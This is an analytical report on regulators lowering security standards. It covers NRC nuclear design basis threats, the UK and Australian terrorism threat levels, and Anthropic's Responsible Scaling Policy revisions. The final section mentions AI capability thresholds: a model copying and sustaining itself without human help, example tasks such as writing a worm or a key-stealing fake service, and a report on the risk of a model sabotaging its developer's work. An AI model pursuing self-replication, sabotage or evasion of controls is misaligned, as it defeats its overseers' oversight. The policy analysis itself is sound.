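GAO thought the analysts' procedure was "generally logical and well defined", but objected that they had consulted the industry while they were still assessing the intelligence. This created the appearance that they had made changes because of what the industry considered feasible to defend against. NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of whether the required defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. The officials conceded some of the criticism by citing reasonableness, because how reasonable a defence is depends on the plant and its budget, and GAO wanted the threat analysts to leave such questions to the commissioners.

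The auditors reported only an appearance of industry influence because they could not establish why the analysts had changed their minds. They had seen much more than the public. They compared successive drafts with the industry's written comments, read the commissioners' votes and produced a secret version of their findings. They could establish that the industry had objected, that the analysts had then made several of the changes it wanted, and that the intelligence had not changed in the meantime. But the analysts could have reread the same reports and reached a different conclusion, particularly since the evidence about attacks on nuclear plants was so thin.

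Some of the evidence favours the NRC. Its analysts had rejected the industry's objections to the violent insider and to one of the weapons. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO they had no information contradicting the NRC's reading of the threat, though they stressed how uncertain it was. GAO was therefore right to stop short of saying the industry had dictated the changes.

Appearances matter more when the evidence is secret. When a regulator publishes its evidence, readers can check whether it supports the conclusion, but the public has little except the procedure by which to judge a design basis threat. If the same analysts hear about costs while they are assessing the attackers, the public can't tell a well-founded reduction from a concession, and the regulator can't release the intelligence that would justify the reduction.

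GAO recommended that an office other than the one analysing the threat handle the industry's comments. In a letter printed with the audit, the NRC explained that it had combined threat analysis and industry comment to issue a new standard quickly after September 2001, and had since returned to analysing the threat first. GAO was not satisfied, because threat analysis is continuous and the analysts would still be meeting the industry between revisions.

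GAO also asked the commissioners to write down how they decided which threats were too much for a private guard force. The NRC objected that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement, and that their votes already explained their decisions. GAO answered that it wanted only general criteria, and that the votes showed commissioners using different ones. GAO's argument is stronger. At the commissioners' request, their lawyers had analysed what makes an attacker an "enemy of the United States", but GAO found no agreed definition. Without one, the commissioners can apply the exemption to any weapon that is expensive to defend against.

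Excluding a weapon from the threats a plant must plan for also shifts responsibility for defending against it from the operator to others. The NRC said that defence against some threats was mainly the federal government's responsibility, working with states and local police. That fits the IAEA's scheme, in which the state deals with attackers too strong for the operator. But the NRC's mock attacks did not directly test how outside forces would respond, so a plant could pass without any check on whether help would arrive in time.

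### Similar material under two agencies

The NRC also regulates private companies that store and process weapons-grade material, mostly under contract to the Energy Department. In 2000 it tightened their requirements so that the material would get protection comparable to that of similar material at the department's own sites. Both agencies adopted stricter but different standards after September 2001. GAO objected in an unclassified summary of September 2007 that terrorists could build a nuclear device from the material wherever they stole it. It recommended a common design basis threat, but both agencies refused.

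GAO traced part of the difference to the Energy Department's use of the Postulated Threat. The NRC had helped write the 2003 edition but did not think it applied to commercial sites. The NRC had also limited its own design basis threat to what it thought a private guard force could handle. Since September 2001, the two agencies had not fully shared classified information about how terrorists might misuse the material.

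In a letter to Congressman Christopher Shays that October, the NRC (2007) defended the difference. Its chairman, Dale Klein, wrote that the two agencies' sites held different forms and quantities of material, which were not equally attractive to terrorists. He added that the Postulated Threat was a Defense Department product that did not represent the intelligence community as a whole, and he cited the document's own warning against relying on it alone.

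Klein's point about the material could justify different protection, since some forms are harder to turn into a weapon than others, and experts with clearance could check what each site holds. The limits of private guards are a weaker reason. If terrorists could make the same bomb from the material at either kind of site, the government could arm the private guards better, as GAO proposed, or send its own. At the time, the companies did not have the same legal authority as the department's sites to acquire automatic weapons or use deadly force. The NRC agreed that both powers could help and was already writing rules on weapons. Stronger guards would have removed much of the reason for assuming weaker attackers, but the NRC still rejected a common standard.

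### Shorter rules and weaker protection, 2025–26

The Energy Department rewrote its orders for experimental reactors in 2025 but did not publish them until February 2026. Outsiders learned of the changes from NPR that January, so critics could object only after the department had finished.

A regulator can weaken protection considerably by changing a single number, even though it can delete pages that duplicate other rules without making anyone less safe. Whether deleting a requirement weakens protection depends on whether something else still obliges the operator to achieve the same result. Readers can check the NRC's rewrite this way because the commission published a long explanation and invited comments until 27 July 2026.

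In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The full proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), gives the same reason. It estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, and nearly all of this would go to the industry. For reactors, the proposal would keep the existing design basis threat as the standard that guards must meet, but it would loosen several rules about how operators meet that standard and exempt some sites from it.

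Some of the deletions look harmless. The current rules prescribe a level of lighting so that guards can see intruders. The NRC would drop that requirement because modern sensors can detect people better than a guard can in dim light, and operators would still have to detect intruders at all times. It would also remove the provisions on reactors' use of mixed-oxide fuel, which have never applied to anyone.

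The change to guard numbers is harder to defend as a simple clean-up of the rules. Every plant must now have at least ten armed responders. The proposal would let each operator decide how many it needs to protect against the assumed attackers. If a plant could do that with eight, the old minimum would have wasted money, but the NRC would have to rely on tests to know, and the proposal would also reduce some of the testing. Operators would run two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of once a year. The NRC's reason is that operators' mature training programmes have consistently kept guards' skills up. Each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year, but fewer guards would practise in it, while plants would also be free to employ fewer guards.

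Operators could also replace their own responders with local police or other outside forces, although they would need the commission's approval to rely on them entirely. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (UCS, 2026) that police could be delayed by other duties and lack the training and resources to fight terrorists. The objection is serious, at least for existing reactors, where a few minutes could decide whether attackers reach vital equipment. It may matter less for a future design that releases little radiation even after an attack.

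The proposal would also change what the guards have to prevent. They must currently protect against significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The new objective would instead require them to prevent a release of radiation above certain dose limits. UCS said this would allow attacks that released more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC said existing reactors could comply by continuing to prevent core damage. The two statements are compatible, because preventing core damage would satisfy the rule but would no longer be required of an operator who could keep the release below the limits.

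The proposal would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout much of the security rule. Klein's 2007 letter described the design basis threat as the largest threat that private facilities must be able to defeat with "high assurance". The NRC relies on a 2016 decision in which the commissioners called the two phrases functionally equivalent and rejected a "zero risk" mentality. If the phrases are equivalent, the new wording changes nothing. But the commissioners' warning suggests that someone had been reading "high" as stricter, and inspectors could no longer read the rule that way.

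The clearest reduction in scope affects spent fuel in dry storage. Once fuel is in sealed casks outside an operating reactor's protected area, some operators could choose a different set of security rules and would no longer have to defend the fuel against the design basis threat. The NRC argues that sabotage would do much less harm with no working reactor on the site and the fuel in robust casks. This is a claim about exposure, and outsiders can at least check where the fuel is. Operators already ask for exemptions or alternative measures for such sites, and NRC staff proposed similar changes for closed reactors in January 2024, well before the executive order. This change is probably the best-supported loosening in the proposal. Its drawback is that the NRC would no longer consider a separate request from each site before relaxing the requirement.

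Reactors could be exempted from most of the physical security rule in a similar way. An owner would have to show that the assumed attackers could not cause a release above the dose limits even if no guard or operator did anything to stop them. This could reward designers who build safer reactors. It also makes the design basis threat more important, because if the NRC later assumed fewer attackers or weaker weapons, more reactors would pass the analysis, and their owners could eliminate armed guards rather than just reduce their number.

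When the NRC (2026) announced the proposal on 23 June, it quoted its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, as saying that the rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". His point about technology fits the proposal, which gives detailed reasons for letting operators use new sensors and designs. His point about threats fits less well, because the NRC kept the existing design basis threat as the standard for reactors, when it could have revised it if attackers had become weaker.

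Edwin Lyman, the nuclear power safety director at UCS, said the clear objective was simply to save owners money. The executive order and the savings estimate support much of this, but "simply" is an overstatement because some of the changes have older and better reasons. Lyman also criticised the NRC for recently abolishing its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. In 2003, the threat analysts whom GAO wanted to keep separate from the industry worked in that office. Whoever does their work now will need the same separation.

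The order has also helped stop some planned increases in protection. According to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026), the commission dropped three proposed rules in February 2026, partly because the order had changed its priorities. The rules, one of which dated from 2007, were meant to improve security for spent fuel and an underground repository. Dropping them did not loosen existing requirements, but operators will not have to provide the extra protection.

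UCS welcomed one stricter rule in the June proposal. Companies that hold high-assay low-enriched uranium, which the NRC now considers more dangerous than it used to, would have to guard it more closely against theft. Many of the experimental reactors now seeking licences would run on this fuel, and terrorists might find it useful for a weapon.

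## National terrorism threat levels that were lowered

Analysts who set a national threat level expect to raise and lower it as plots come to light and fall apart, so lowering it doesn't go back on a commitment. The government has good reason to leave a design basis threat unchanged for years, because a reactor's operator buys fences and hires guards to meet it. The US Energy Department did go back on a commitment when it cut the attacking force assumed in its design basis threat before its sites had met the higher requirement.

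The analysts can still be wrong, and people tend to question their judgment only after an attack. Britain lowered its threat level six weeks before the London bombings of July 2005. Australia lowered its threat level in 2022 and raised it again in 2024, sixteen months before the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025.

### London, May 2005

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which pools what the British government knows about terrorism, began setting the country's threat level in 2003. The scale then had seven grades and was secret. In November 2003, JTAC raised the level to "severe general", the third-highest grade, because of credible intelligence that terrorists were planning an attack. The authorities broke up that plot, but intelligence about other plots emerged during 2004, and JTAC did not change the level.

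By November 2004, the UK's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) knew of no credible current plot, but it kept the threat level at "severe general" because several investigations were at an early stage and it thought some of the suspects were probably planning something. It took the same view in February 2005. By May, investigators had followed up those leads and discounted them, and on 26 May JTAC lowered the level by one grade to "substantial". On 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on three London Underground trains and a bus.

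The best account of the decision is the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Report into the London Terrorist Attacks on 7 July 2005* (2006). The committee's nine parliamentarians could read classified assessments and question the heads of the agencies, although the prime minister appointed them and could remove sensitive passages from their report. The committee found that JTAC lowered the level mainly because it had no intelligence about a group with both the intent and the ability to attack. Eliza Manningham-Buller, then head of MI5, told the committee that officials had also believed, wrongly, that the arrests of 2004 had weakened the terrorists.

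The committee concluded that the reduction was "not unreasonable" on the intelligence available at the time. It even suggested that the new level was too high under JTAC's own definitions. "Substantial" meant that terrorists could attack and currently intended to, and JTAC had just written that it knew of no such group. The analysts chose "substantial" anyway because of so much other worrying activity, and in effect had already made some allowance for plots they could not see.

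Whether they allowed enough depends on how many plots MI5 would have noticed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts initially put the chance that some group is preparing an attack at 30%. If investigators would detect 60% of such groups, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 15%. If they would detect only 20%, it should fall only to about 26%.

MI5 could investigate only some of its main suspects, who numbered about 250 in 2001, more than 500 by July 2004 and around 800 by July 2005. Its officers had come across two of the bombers, Mohammed Siddeque Khan and Shazad Tanweer, on the periphery of other investigations, but had not identified them because more urgent cases came first. The committee called those choices understandable. JTAC reasoned sensibly from the intelligence it had, but the committee did not publish the share of suspects that MI5 could cover, so readers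 can't judge whether JTAC gave enough weight to the gaps in that intelligence.

In its assessment of 26 May, JTAC acknowledged that there might be attack planning it didn't know about, and said an attack "might well be mounted" without warning. But in a report for the transport industry the same month, it described rail attacks as an attractive option for terrorists, then said nothing suggested a current threat to British railways or the Underground. It didn't explicitly remind readers that investigators could miss a plot. The committee asked JTAC to state the limits of its knowledge in a standard form every time. Charles Clarke, the Home Secretary, thought it very difficult to build a system that prompts action on intelligence the government doesn't have. The committee partly agreed, since a level that always reflected the worst case wouldn't help people decide where to put guards.

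### The effect on preparedness

JTAC set separate levels for individual sectors, and government departments used these to set "alert states", which determined security measures. When JTAC lowered the national level in May 2005, it did not change the sector levels. Land transport, including the Underground, stayed at "substantial", where it had been for some time. Transport security officials did not tell the industry about the national change, and the Metropolitan Police said it had not materially affected how they deployed officers against terrorism.

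The committee accepted that the reduction probably had no effect on the alertness of the emergency services or on the chances of preventing the bombings, though the police had an interest in saying so. The evidence on transport is better because the committee could check the levels and guidance behind it. By this report's definition, JTAC lowered the level without loosening anything.

In March 2005 the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of agency heads and senior officials, had concluded that suicide attacks would not become the norm in Europe, although British citizens had already attempted them abroad. The parliamentary committee was less comfortable with this judgement than with the reduction, because it might have affected how alert the authorities were to the kind of attack that came in July. The judgement changed no published grade or formal requirement, but it may have mattered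 more than the reduction.

If a lower level changes nothing, it does no harm, but it is hard to see why the level exists. The committee raised this problem and asked for a system that would help people choose their security measures. It also found that the arrangements confused officials and ministers as well as the public. After someone leaked a summary of the May assessment to the *New York Times*, journalists speculated that the agencies had seen no danger of an attack. They focused on the sentence saying that no known group had both the intent and the ability to attack, and few mentioned the warning a few lines later.

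### Changes to the British system

The national level was back at "severe general" by August 2005. The government then reviewed the system, and the Home Office (2006) announced that from 1 August 2006 it would publish the national level and explain how analysts set it. According to the Birmingham Post's *UK terror threat goes live*, officials also reduced the seven grades to five by merging two kinds of "severe" and dropping "negligible". People no longer had to rely on leaks to learn the level. The published level didn't show how much the analysts had missed, although the UK Government now warns on its threat levels page that intelligence is only ever likely to reveal part of the picture.

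British analysts have since lowered the level many times without much controversy. According to Q Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work*, the level has reached "critical" four times, once in 2006, once in 2007 and twice in 2017. It came down within days each time. JTAC also lowered it from "severe" to "substantial" in November 2019, February 2021 and February 2022. JTAC reversed the first reduction after a year and the second after nine months, but the third lasted more than four years.

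That period ended on 30 April 2026, the day after a stabbing in Golders Green, a part of London with a large Jewish population. In *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026), the government said that it had raised the level to "severe" not solely because of the stabbing, but also because the danger from Islamist and extreme right-wing terrorists based in Britain had been growing for some time. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told a parliamentary committee the same day that JTAC had made its assessment independently, and also wrote in *UK National Threat Level* (2026) that it had considered all relevant intelligence. Both accounts may be true, but if the threat had already been growing, it is reasonable to ask why the level rose the day after an attack. Because the scale has only five levels, modest new evidence can move an estimate that was already near a boundary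 into the next level. Analysts may also find it easier to raise the level after an attack, when nobody will ask them to justify it.

In October 2026, the head of MI5 still described a growing threat and attributed a significant part of it to the extreme right, according to Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*.

### Australia from "probable" to "possible" and back

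The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, sets Australia's terrorism threat level on a rising scale of "not expected", "possible", "probable", "expected" and "certain". ASIO raised the level to "probable" in September 2014, during the rise of Islamic State, and kept it there until 28 November 2022, when it lowered the level to "possible".

The government endorsed the decision in the Department of Home Affairs' *National terrorism threat level* (2022). It said that the factors behind the 2014 increase had gone or weakened, and that fewer violent extremists intended to attack in Australia. According to News4JAX's *Australia reduces national terrorism threat to 'possible'* (2022), Mike Burgess, ASIO's director-general, gave more specific causes. He said that Islamic State had lost its battles in the Middle East and that al-Qaida's propaganda was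 failing to connect with young people in the West. These are claims about the danger itself. Outsiders could easily confirm Islamic State's defeat but had to take ASIO's word for the number of extremists in Australia.

Burgess told journalists that day that espionage and foreign interference had replaced terrorism as the country's main security concern (Department of Home Affairs, 2022). He said ASIO was investigating fewer terrorism cases but would still give its full attention to any sign of a threat to life. A security service that wants to move staff to other work has a motive to find that terrorism has declined, but his statements contain no evidence that ASIO wanted to move staff before it reached that finding.

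AUSTRAC's *Australia's national terrorism threat level downgraded* (2022) quoted Burgess as saying of the reduction, "'Possible' does not mean 'negligible'." AUSTRAC, which polices money laundering and the financing of terrorism, was cautioning the businesses that report to it not to assume that the lower threat level meant a lower risk of terrorist financing. Burgess also thought it plausible that a terrorist would kill someone in Australia within the next 12 months, according to Editorji's *Australia downgrades its national terrorism threat level* (2022).

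Some of Burgess's message got lost, as JTAC's warning had in 2005. Greg Barton, a terrorism scholar who took Burgess's words seriously, wrote in The Conversation's *Is the terrorism threat over* that Burgess had told Australians they could stop worrying about an attack for the time being. That is a strange summary, because Burgess also said in the speech that somebody might well die. Many people would understand news of a lowered threat level the same way Barton did.

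Two weeks after ASIO lowered Australia's threat level, three people killed two police officers and a neighbour at Wieambilla in rural Queensland. The police later called it a religiously motivated terrorist attack, while an inquest heard psychiatric evidence that the killers shared a delusional illness. The case counts against ASIO's decision only if the attack was terrorism.

ASIO raised the level back to "probable" in August 2024. In ASIO's statement, *National Terrorism Threat Level*, Burgess cited a worsening security environment and warned that a wider war in the Middle East could fuel radicalisation. He stood by the 2022 decision to lower the level, since ASIO had been investigating fewer extremists able and willing to attack at the time. He also recalled saying in 2022 that he could "almost guarantee" the level would have to rise again at some point. The prediction was safe because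 he set no date, but it was still useful, since people who expect a level to change are less likely to see a later increase as an admission that lowering it was a mistake.

On 14 December 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach. Australia's threat level was "probable", and Burgess said that evening that he did not expect to change it. ASIO had explained in 2024 that "probable" meant a better than even chance of an attack, or of preparations for one, within a year. The 2022 reduction can't have directly made anyone less vigilant at Bondi, because ASIO had reversed it by then. It could have done so indirectly if governments had cut counter-terrorism budgets while the level was low and then been slow to restore them.

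A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, may be able to settle how well Australia prepared. It heard 340 witnesses over 62 days, according to SBS News' *What we've learnt so far from the Antisemitism Royal Commission* (2026). It also refused a government request to keep ASIO's documents on counter-terrorism funding secret, as J-Wire's *Antisemitism inquiry gets full counter-terrorism data* (2026) reported in June. Those documents should be better evidence of preparedness than the threat level is. The commissioner, Virginia Bell, has delayed her final report because of concerns within the Jewish community, according to SBS News' *Antisemitism royal commission to report later than planned* (2026). Head Topics' *Steven Lowy calls for antisemitism to be pushed to fringes* gives the new date as 18 December 2026.

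### The American colour code

In March 2002 the Bush administration introduced a five-colour scale of terrorism threat levels for the United States, rising from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. Officials raised the national level from yellow to orange five times by the end of 2003 and lowered it to yellow each time. They never lowered it to blue or green. They kept the level for air travel at orange from August 2006 until the government replaced the system in April 2011.

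In *Color Bind* (2007), Jacob Shapiro and Dara Kay Cohen argued that the system failed because it depended on trust that the government had not earned. Most of the people who protect likely targets in the United States work for state and city police forces or for companies that run ports, power stations and shopping centres. These employers have to pay for overtime if they respond to a raised threat level, and the federal government usually can't order them to respond. They will bear the cost only if they can see the intelligence or trust the officials who have seen it. The government shared few details, so it needed their trust, but its vague alerts did little to build it. Shapiro and Cohen proposed a system based on procedures that the recipients of alerts would regard as fair.

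The American level never went below yellow, the middle grade of its scale. That alone probably doesn't explain the system's problems, because the British level has never fallen below its own middle grade since the government began publishing it, and it has mostly been at "severe". One difference is that British analysts set the level themselves, while in the United States a cabinet member did. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote in 2009 that colleagues had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election and that he had wondered whether politics was involved. Others who were present denied it. The British system also lets people who know the sites choose the security measures, so a change in the national level doesn't automatically impose costs on them.

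Under the system that replaced the colours in 2011, each alert has an end date and lapses unless officials extend it. Officials now have to give a reason for continuing a warning, whereas before they had to decide that the country was safer in order to lower the level, and take the blame if they were wrong. British levels have no expiry date, although JTAC reviews them regularly. Expiry dates suit warnings about particular plots better than judgements about the general danger, which doesn't end on a set date.

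### Judging a reduction by what happened next

An attack can follow even a correct decision to lower the threat level. People naturally tend to treat the attack as evidence that the decision was a mistake, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. Suppose the lower level means a 10% chance of an attack in any given year. Over ten years at that level, the chance of at least one attack is about 65%, so anyone who declares the level wrong after the first attack will probably end up blaming analysts whose estimate was accurate.

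An attack after a threat level is lowered is some evidence that the analysts were wrong to lower it. Suppose the higher level means a 30% chance of an attack within a year, the lower level means a 10% chance, and an observer is 80% confident that the analysts were right to lower it. If an attack follows within the year, the observer's confidence should fall to about 57%. If there is no attack, it should rise to about 84%. An attack should count against the analysts more than a quiet year counts in their favor, but in this example they are still more likely to have been right than wrong after one attack.

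An attack is even weaker evidence that a reduction was wrong when the two threat levels are close together. British intelligence analysts generally use "likely" for a chance of 55–75% and "highly likely" for 80–90%. If the current threat levels follow that convention, an attack is still more likely than not after a move from "severe" (highly likely) to "substantial" (likely). With the midpoint of each range, an attack should lower the same observer's confidence that the reduction was right from 80% to only about 75%.

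Showing that reductions were mistaken would take a long record. If ten yearly forecasts each gave a 10% chance of an attack, three or more years with an attack would cast doubt on them, but this would happen about 7% of the time even if the forecasts were right. With fifty such forecasts, the expected number of years with an attack is five if the true risk is 10% and fifteen if it is 30%. A rule that rejected the forecasts only if ten or more years had an attack would be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case.

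No country has fifty years of records at one threat level. Researchers could combine several countries or use shorter periods, but attacks come in clusters, so fifty three-month periods provide less evidence than fifty independent forecasts. Researchers would also need to know what the analysts were predicting. The British government's April 2026 announcement said that an attack was highly likely "in the next six months". The government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026), published a day later, defined the same level without the time limit. A forecast with no end date can't be scored, because an attack in any future year would fit it.

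The researchers would also have to decide whether to count foiled plots. Burgess counted 11 attacks in Australia between 2014 and 2022 and another 21 that the authorities had stopped, according to Lokmat Times' *Australia lowers terror threat level* (2022). Eleven attacks in a little over eight years, if spread at random, would mean at least one attack in about three years out of four, which fits "probable" well. Including the foiled plots would almost triple the number. Leaving them out has a worse drawback, because a high threat level may lead to more guards and arrests and so prevent attacks, which would make an effective warning look exaggerated.

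The clearest sign of a mistake in a record like this would be attacks during far more of the periods at a low threat level than that level implied, especially soon after reductions. If attacks were as common at the low level as at the high one, the problem would be bigger, because the levels would give no information about the danger.

It makes more sense to judge a single reduction by how the decision was made than by its outcome. The parliamentary committee did this in 2006 and again in its *Review of the Intelligence on the London Terrorist Attacks on 7 July* (2009), which looked more closely at the bombers. An inquiry can ask whether the analysts ignored a report they had, whether a minister or a budget influenced them, and whether they would have raised the level on equally good evidence pointing the other way. It can also check the smaller judgements behind the decision, such as JTAC's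 belief in May 2005 that arrests had weakened the terrorists and that the remaining leads were harmless. Security services make such judgements every week, so they could find out how often they are wrong without waiting for fifty years of data on attacks.

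## Anthropic's thresholds and security standard, 2023–2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and pays to comply with it, whereas a security service that lowers a threat level usually doesn't pay for the guards. The company published the policy in September 2023 and revised it in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. Most of the argument has been about two changes. In 2024 Anthropic replaced a numerical test of a model's ability to act on its own. In 2025 it narrowed the list of thieves its security had to stop, eight days before announcing that it had put that security in place.

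### The safety levels of 2023

The policy dealt with catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for harmless systems such as chess programs. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, which might provide some information about biological weapons but were too unreliable to be useful. A model reached ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

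Each level required two sets of safeguards, one for training and storing a model and another for letting people use it. To train an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's filters. Before Anthropic could release the model, experts also had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training or delay the release.

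The tests for misuse were still in development, but the autonomy test had a numerical threshold. A model would reach ASL-3 if it passed at least half of a set of tasks that a human expert could each finish in roughly two to eight hours. The policy gave five example tasks, including building a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys and writing a simple worm that spreads to unprotected computers.

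A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that anyone could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. This made the test more cautious than the 50% figure suggests. A model with a 7% chance of success on each independent try would pass a task about half the time, so it could trigger ASL-3.

Anthropic planned to run the tests every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It wanted the tests to trigger while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of real danger, so that a fourfold increase between tests would not take the model into danger.

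Version 1.0 also set out how Anthropic could loosen the rules. If a model triggered a test, the company would pause training and investigate. If it found the test too cautious, it could write a new one, but had to amend the policy with the board's approval before resuming training. A model could move back down to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. Information available from other companies' language models did not count, because Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The company would substantially loosen the rules in response to a rival only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and would consult governments first.

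### The new autonomy threshold

Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, a model that could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks would no longer need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic would test the model further and "aim" to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model could do such tasks. The standard became compulsory only when a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI.

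Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of normal progress in one. It estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, the product of a 4.2-fold increase in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements made after training. Two such years make 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. The threefold figure was an informal guess. If it were twofold, the threshold would be only about 550-fold. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a detailed comparison of the two versions, pointed out another weakness. By the time a company has observed a thousandfold increase over the past year, progress will be even faster.

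A model that can do a junior researcher's whole job can presumably do most tasks that take an expert an afternoon, but the reverse isn't true. The new trigger therefore comes later, so the change loosened the threshold. Anthropic said it had chosen the old trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed the abilities it described did not require ASL-3. A claim about the danger is the right kind of reason for changing a threshold, but Anthropic published no new evidence for this claim alongside the change.

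Version 1.0 does lend it some support. Anthropic wrote there that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past even simple measures against stealing its own weights. If so, the old trigger had always included a large margin of caution. There is also no sign that Anthropic dropped the trigger because a model was about to reach it. Stein-Perlman criticized how the company had tested Claude 3 Opus but accepted that the model had not crossed the threshold. The change looks like a reasonable correction, but Anthropic published too little to support it.

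Version 2.0 was stricter in some ways. It set a threshold, with safeguards attached, for automated AI research, which had appeared in version 1.0 only among guesses about ASL-4. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic would compare what attackers could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, so dangerous information that spread later would no longer make a model look safer.

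But a new footnote made it easier for Anthropic to cite competitors as a reason to weaken its safeguards. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. Version 1.0 had required an emergency close to global catastrophe and a consultation with governments, but a single developer without equivalent safeguards might now be enough. Stein-Perlman thought the idea was sound but wanted Anthropic to promise a much blunter warning, such as a statement of how many deaths a year it expected its own models to cause.

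### A missed deadline and a longer interval

When Anthropic replaced version 1.0, it reviewed its compliance with that version. Its public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists four shortcomings from the policy's first year. Anthropic had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the example autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which it called an ambiguity in the old wording. Some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests had not been designed to provide the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these shortcomings had posed no more than minimal risk to safety.

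Anthropic then doubled the interval between tests to six months. A three-day delay is about 3% of a three-month interval, so on its own it would justify a short grace period, not another three months. Anthropic's better reason was that the old schedule had pushed its teams to test often instead of making the tests more thorough. The missing techniques fit that explanation. But the interval exists to catch improvements that don't show up as extra training, such as better prompting and software that lets a model use tools, and these could now build up for twice as long before anyone checked. Anthropic still required tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

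Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for 2024 but would be uncomfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous. He also pointed out that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. If it checked after five and a half months and again two months later, it would start the full tests late without breaking the rule. He accepted that the company did not intend this.

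Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the three-day delay, which outsiders would probably not have discovered otherwise. But the disclosure came with a new rule under which the same tests would have been on time. Stockton complained that the Energy Department changed the rules it could not meet, and the same complaint applies here, though on a much smaller scale.

### SaferAI's criticism

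SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI developers' risk management, argued that version 2.0 was weaker and vaguer. It said Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions, and was in effect asking the public to trust it. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly objected that employees would now design the tests as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with a huge incentive to release the model.

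Anthropic responded to this kind of concern in its list of changes. It wrote that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also thought the science was too immature to establish how large a buffer a model needed. Instead of using a pass mark, the company now had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, but its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide whether the company had met it.

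The old 50% threshold was also less precise than it looked. Anthropic had called its five tasks examples and placeholders, and a model has to pass three of the five to reach 50%. A model able to pass 60% of all such tasks would still fall short on about 32% of random sets of five. Even close readers disagreed about what the threshold was. Stein-Perlman at first accused Anthropic of misdescribing it in a test report, then withdrew the accusation after others showed him that the 50% applied to tasks of a certain type, not to those five specifically.

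Still, version 2.0 gave outsiders nothing as simple to ask about as a model's score against a pass mark. Later events support SaferAI on this point. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models could replace an entry-level researcher, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic was probably right that the 2023 tasks would have become outdated quickly. But it could have replaced them and published a new pass mark before each round of testing, which would have addressed most of SaferAI's complaint.

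On security, version 1.0 referred broadly to non-state attackers. Version 2.0 was more precise in this respect, listing which groups Anthropic had to be protected against and which it did not. One participant in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post considered this more important than the details the company had dropped. Because of the list, readers could see what Anthropic removed seven months later.

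### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, differs from its predecessor mainly in one footnote. Anthropic had previously promised to control "most insider risk" and had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised to control "basic insider risk", and the footnote excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard.

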